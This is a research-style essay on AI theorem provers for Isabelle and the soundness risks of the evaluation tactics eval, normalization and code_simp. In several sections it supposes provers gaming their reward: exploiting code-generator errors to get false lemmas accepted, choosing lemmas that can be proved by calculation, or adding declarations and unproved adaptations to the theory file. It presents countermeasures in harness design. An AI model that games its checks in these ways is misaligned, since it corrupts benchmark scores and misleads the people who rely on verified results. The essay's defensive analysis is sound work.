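ProofAug runs its tactics on more statements than DSP does. The model writes a full proof, and the program replaces each part that fails with sorry. It then tries to fill these gaps with its tactics, including eval, and with Sledgehammer. If it can't fill a gap, it discards the surrounding block and tries to prove the statement that the block was meant to establish, going back as far as the original theorem if necessary. With 100 attempts per problem, this raised the score from 49.2% to 52.5%. A mixture of prompting strategies reached 61.9%.

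Liu and colleagues list what their program can read from Isabelle after each step: the goals, the current proof mode, the available facts, whether an error occurred and whether the theorem is finished. They do not include the list of oracles. The program could have retrieved it with one more command, but the algorithm did not require it.

### Minilang and the agents of 2026

*IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minilang, a simplified proof language for Isabelle that language models can learn more easily than Isar, the standard one. It translates about 285,000 AFP proofs into Minilang as training material. Two 7-billion-parameter models learned from these proofs by imitation. The better one proved 69.1% of the theorems in an updated PISA test set on the first attempt and 79.2% within eight.

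Most Minilang proofs state intermediate results and leave the details to an improved Sledgehammer. But the language's APPLY command can run any Isabelle tactic, including all three evaluation methods. The translation into Minilang removed a tactic wherever Sledgehammer could replace it, which reduced APPLY from 37.2% of commands to 6.7%. This may have made eval a larger share of the remaining tactics, because Sledgehammer usually can't do large calculations, so calls to eval are more likely to remain than calls to auto.

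Xu and colleagues argue that Minilang's operations reduce to Isabelle's existing ones and so add "no new threats to soundness in comparison to Isar". This is correct, but Isar includes eval and normalization, so Minilang is equally exposed to their errors.

The same group later published the benchmark NTP4VC in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026). It contains 600 verification conditions, the statements one must prove to show that a program meets its specification, drawn from sources such as the Linux kernel and the Contiki operating system. Each has its own theory file. A proof counts if the proof assistant accepts it within ten minutes and it contains no fake proof such as sorry or admit. In January 2026, Sledgehammer solved 18% of the Isabelle versions, and the best language model solved 11.5% within eight attempts.

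By July, AoA, the system presented in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), had solved 89.2% of the half of this benchmark that covers algorithms and data structures. It also solved every miniF2F problem it was given, at an average cost of 17 cents. AoA involves no training. A general-purpose model (GPT 6 sol for the miniF2F result) edits a tree that shows each proof step beside the goals it leaves open. When the model reports that it has finished, AoA checks that no subgoal or error remains.

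Xu and colleagues compared AoA with Amazon's Isabelle Agent, which edits the text of a theory file, and let both use all of Isabelle's proof automation. They mention no exceptions, so both were allowed to use eval and normalization.

| System | Use of Isabelle | Version | Evaluation methods | A proof counts if | Words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | Testing | 2021 | Program tries eval | Isabelle verifies it | sorry, oops |
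| ProofAug | Testing | 2022 | Program tries eval | Isabelle reports the theorem as proved | sorry, which the program uses as a placeholder |
| Minilang | Training data and testing | 2024 | Available through APPLY | Isabelle's check succeeds | None stated |
| NTP4VC | Testing | 2024 | No ban stated | Isabelle accepts it in ten minutes | sorry, admit |
| AoA | Testing | 2025-2 | All automation allowed | No subgoals or errors remain | None stated |

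No paper in the table mentions inspecting oracles. None bans code_simp, and there would be no reason to ban it on grounds of trust, because it adds no oracle tag to the proofs that use it.

### AI work on seL4

Verified systems software is a more demanding test because people intend to rely on the results. *PROMISE* (2026) tries to prove 223 theorems from the seL4 development. A theorem counts as proved only if the generated proof closes the goal and the whole theory then builds. This is better than checking only that the goal has disappeared, because the build rejects proofs that work in isolation but fail in the file. Under Isabelle's normal settings, the build also rejects sorry, but it accepts eval and normalization.

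*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a model fine-tuned to propose proof steps. A rule-based program repairs errors in the steps, and Isabelle executes the result. Other tools discard any proof state for which they find a counterexample. This filter can safely use generated code, because a wrong counterexample only makes the search abandon a state it could have proved.

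*IsabeLLM* (2026), which is aimed at verifying consensus algorithms, works on a user-supplied theory file. The Isabelle server tries to build the file, a model receives the unproved lemma with its context, and Sledgehammer attempts any lines that still fail.

Evaluation probably plays a small part in most seL4 proofs, because their goals describe what a program does in every possible state and so contain variables. But kernel code also works with machine words, and a Poly/ML update in December 2025 introduced a faulty bit shift that affected a 32-bit word. If an AI prover for such code is allowed to use eval, its harness should record that permission.

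### Training on accepted proofs

Training a model to imitate human proofs does not reward it for finding a flaw in Isabelle. That incentive arises when training depends on which of the model's own proofs Isabelle accepts.

An early case is a version of Thor trained by expert iteration, in which a model attempts problems, adds the accepted proofs to its training data and starts again. In the DSP comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it solved 35.2% of the miniF2F test set, against 29.9% for ordinary Thor. A language model had translated its extra training problems into Isabelle from informal mathematics. Such translations can be wrong, so some of the goals may have been false, and a model can get a proof of a false goal accepted only by exploiting an error.

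Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, train a model to find its own lemmas instead of receiving them from people. If a system like this rewards proved lemmas as well as the target theorem, the model can choose which statements it is rewarded for proving. It could then collect rewards for many lemmas that can be proved by calculation, or look for a false lemma that Isabelle accepts.

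Reinforcement learning on Isabelle remained rare in 2026. Hou's *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes Isabellm, a prover that can use a small model trained by reinforcement learning to rank the tactics a language model suggests. If such a ranker is rewarded when a tactic closes a goal, training could lead it to rank eval higher for ground goals. Rao, Eiers and Lipizzi's *Neural Theorem Proving* (2025) also lists reinforcement learning among its keywords and tests its proofs in Isabelle.

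Most AI provers are trained on Lean. In the Minilang paper, Xu and colleagues found that only 8 of 58 recent papers on neural theorem proving were based on Isabelle, and they left reinforcement learning with Minilang to future work. A year later, the AoA paper still described specialised provers as built mainly for Lean, usually with reinforcement learning as the last stage of training. For now, then, whether Isabelle systems allow these methods matters mostly for the reliability of test scores. That could change quickly, because a test harness can also supply rewards for training.

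### How many problems need only a calculation?

Nobody appears to have published the number of miniF2F problems that eval solves alone, but the DSP results give an upper limit. Sledgehammer and the eleven tactics, which include eval, together solved about 95 of the 488 problems, so eval alone can solve at most about 95 in ten seconds. The true number is probably much lower, because Sledgehammer and the other ten tactics account for some of the 95, and eval can't attempt a problem with variables. For example, a miniF2F problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n, which eval can't prove because no single calculation covers every n.

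Eval can solve the school problem of showing that 2²⁰¹⁰ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 10, but this depends on how the theory file is written. If the numbers are integers, eval has no difficulty. If they are natural numbers, 2²⁰¹⁰ is far too large for the code Isabelle generates by default, and the file has to import Code_Target_Nat. Two Isabelle versions of a benchmark with the same problems could therefore give different scores because of one import.

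Verification conditions include fewer goals that evaluation can prove. The conditions in NTP4VC contain about eleven quantifiers on average, and most of these range over infinitely many values. A proof may still contain ground steps, and some of the programs involve bit operations or very large numbers. Each file also loads its own project's libraries, so the code equations and adaptations available to eval can differ between problems.

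A proof by computation can be sound and still be weak evidence of the prover's mathematical reasoning. To find the last digit of 2^2010, a student would notice that the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and that 2010 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. Eval computes all 606 digits and takes the last one. That is enough for someone who only needs the theorem, but someone who wants to measure mathematical reasoning learns only that the problem can be solved without it.

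This objection applies equally to simp and code_simp when they finish a goal by calculation, so banning eval would not answer it. A benchmark can address it by first running the automatic tactics on every problem and reporting those scores separately, as Jiang and colleagues did for their whole list. The possibility that a proved theorem is false is a separate problem, and the remedy is to find out what software the proof relied on.

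### What the model is allowed to write

If the model writes only a proof, the benchmark fixes the statement, the definitions and the imports, so eval runs with the benchmark's code equations and adaptations. To prove a false statement, the model has to find an existing error in those adaptations, in the code generator or in Poly/ML.

Isabelle2025-1 corrected a mistake in normalization that was present in the Isabelle versions that DSP, ProofAug, Minilang and NTP4VC used. Fixed imports did not protect against it, because the mistake was in Isabelle itself. DSP's list of tactics did not include normalization, but a model that writes its own proof steps could have called it.

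Fixing the target theorem also protects less than it seems to, because the model still writes the intermediate statements. Jiang and colleagues allowed 100 sketches per problem, or up to 48,800 for the whole benchmark, and each sketch could contain several conjectures that nobody had read. If eval accepted one false conjecture, the target theorem would follow from it, even if the target was false. This is very unlikely to happen by accident in school mathematics, because the calculations involve small numbers and familiar operations. But if a model were rewarded in training for anything Isabelle accepts, the training could make it more likely to produce false conjectures that eval accepts.

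The harness must also ensure that the model writes only a proof. Isabelle proofs can contain ML code, which could let the model do things unrelated to evaluation. And if the harness pastes the model's answer into a theory file as plain text, the answer might continue past the end of the proof and add declarations. AoA helps with the second problem because the model submits proof steps as structured data and cannot type freely into the file.

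A model that writes whole theories has much more influence over eval. It can choose the imports, add code equations and declare unproved adaptations, so the soundness of eval depends on a program that the model has partly written. The model could also change a definition so that the theorem no longer means what the user wanted, and then even a kernel-checked proof would be worthless. An agent that edits source files, such as Amazon's, may or may not have this much influence, depending on which parts of the file the harness protects.

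Verification work often requires new definitions and lemmas, so it is not always practical to forbid the model from writing whole theories. A harness can reduce the risk by taking the final statement and its definitions from a separate file that the model can't change. It can also refuse adaptations, axioms and ML code in the model's part. With those restrictions, eval is about as risky as it is when the model writes only proofs. The harness also has to reject sorry in the whole development, not just the main proof, because eval hides any use of sorry in its code equations.

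### Allow, log or forbid

Someone who designs a harness has roughly three choices.

| Policy | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Unfinished proofs, if the harness also rejects sorry | Nothing, but errors in compiled evaluation go unnoticed |
| Allow and log oracles | Uses of eval and normalization, including those inside other proof methods; someone can recheck them later | One more query for each accepted proof |
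| Forbid | The same uses, before they earn a reward or a point | Goals that are too large for code_simp or simp |

The first policy can be reasonable for a test whose only purpose is to compare systems, provided they all follow the same rule. It is hard to defend for training, because logging the oracles takes so little extra time. The harness only has to look them up when a proof has succeeded. Isabelle then has to search through the new theorem's dependencies, but this adds little to the minutes already spent on the language model and Sledgehammer.

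With a log, researchers can report scores with and without proofs that depend on an oracle. They can also rerun the logged proofs with code_simp in place of eval, allowing more time, and look for trends. If the share of proofs that use normalization rose from almost nothing to 10% during a training run, somebody should read some of those proofs. But logging alone does not stop the model from learning to exploit these methods, because a false theorem earns the same reward as a true one unless someone acts on the log.

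A harness can forbid these methods by searching the proof text for their names or by rejecting any theorem that carries an oracle tag. The text search is easy to add to the existing search for sorry, but it misses indirect uses, such as through the approximation method. The oracle check finds these, within the limits of Isabelle's dependency tracking.

An oracle check has to distinguish inherited tags from new ones. If a model proves an AFP theorem with auto, and auto uses a library lemma proved by eval, the new theorem carries the tag holds_by_evaluation even though the model did not use eval itself. A rule that rejects every tagged theorem would reject this proof too. The tag's name is the same whether eval was used by the model or in the library, so the harness has to check the proposition that the oracle asserted, which Isabelle can store with the tag. It can then ignore assertions that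 were already in the imported theories.

How much a ban would hinder a prover depends on the problems. For miniF2F, it should have little effect. Replacing eval with code_simp in DSP's list would change one word and lose only the problems whose calculation takes code_simp more than ten seconds. The timings by Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest that there might be a few. For work that resembles the Flyspeck enumeration, a ban would rule out the central step of the proof. A model can sometimes replace a long computation with a certificate that the kernel checks, and a ban would at least encourage it to look for one.

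For training, the best default is to withhold the reward from any proof that adds a new oracle assertion and to leave code_simp available. This rules out some large computations, but the model earns no reward for exploiting errors in the code generator. For testing, it is usually enough to log which proofs add oracle assertions, since testing does not train the model and readers can decide whether to use the score that counts those proofs.

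### Has a trained prover exploited them?

No one has documented a trained prover exploiting eval, normalization or code_simp in Isabelle, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Little reinforcement learning has used Isabelle, so few models have had both an incentive to exploit these methods and enough attempts to find a way. Most cases would also have gone unnoticed in a harness that does not log oracles.

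A published score shows only how many problems a system solved. Nearly all benchmark statements are true, so a fraudulent proof of one would produce a theorem that nobody has reason to doubt. The false step would be inside the proof, perhaps among a dozen intermediate claims. A researcher could find it by reading the proof, but systems now solve hundreds of problems at a time, and few people read the solutions.

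All the systems in the table ran on versions of Isabelle that have thm_oracles, so developers who kept the proof texts can still rerun the successful proofs and list the ones that depend on an oracle. For a test set this would probably take an afternoon. Attempts made during training are harder to check, because there are far more of them and developers may not have saved them. If nobody saved the text or the tags, there is no way to find out whether a reward went to a false theorem.

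Mistakes in miniF2F provide a little evidence against exploitation. Liu and colleagues found that the commonly used Isabelle version contained errors that made some problems unprovable, and that these problems made up a noticeable share of the ones provers failed to solve. A system that had found a general way to prove False could have solved them too. (AoA's perfect score presumably comes from a corrected version.)

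A harness could deliberately mix some false statements into the training problems. These have no valid proof, so an accepted proof would reveal an error in Isabelle or in the harness. This check takes almost no extra effort and works even if the error leaves no oracle tag. It would miss a model that had learned to exploit a flaw only on certain kinds of goals, such as those involving bit shifts, unless some of the false statements were of that kind.
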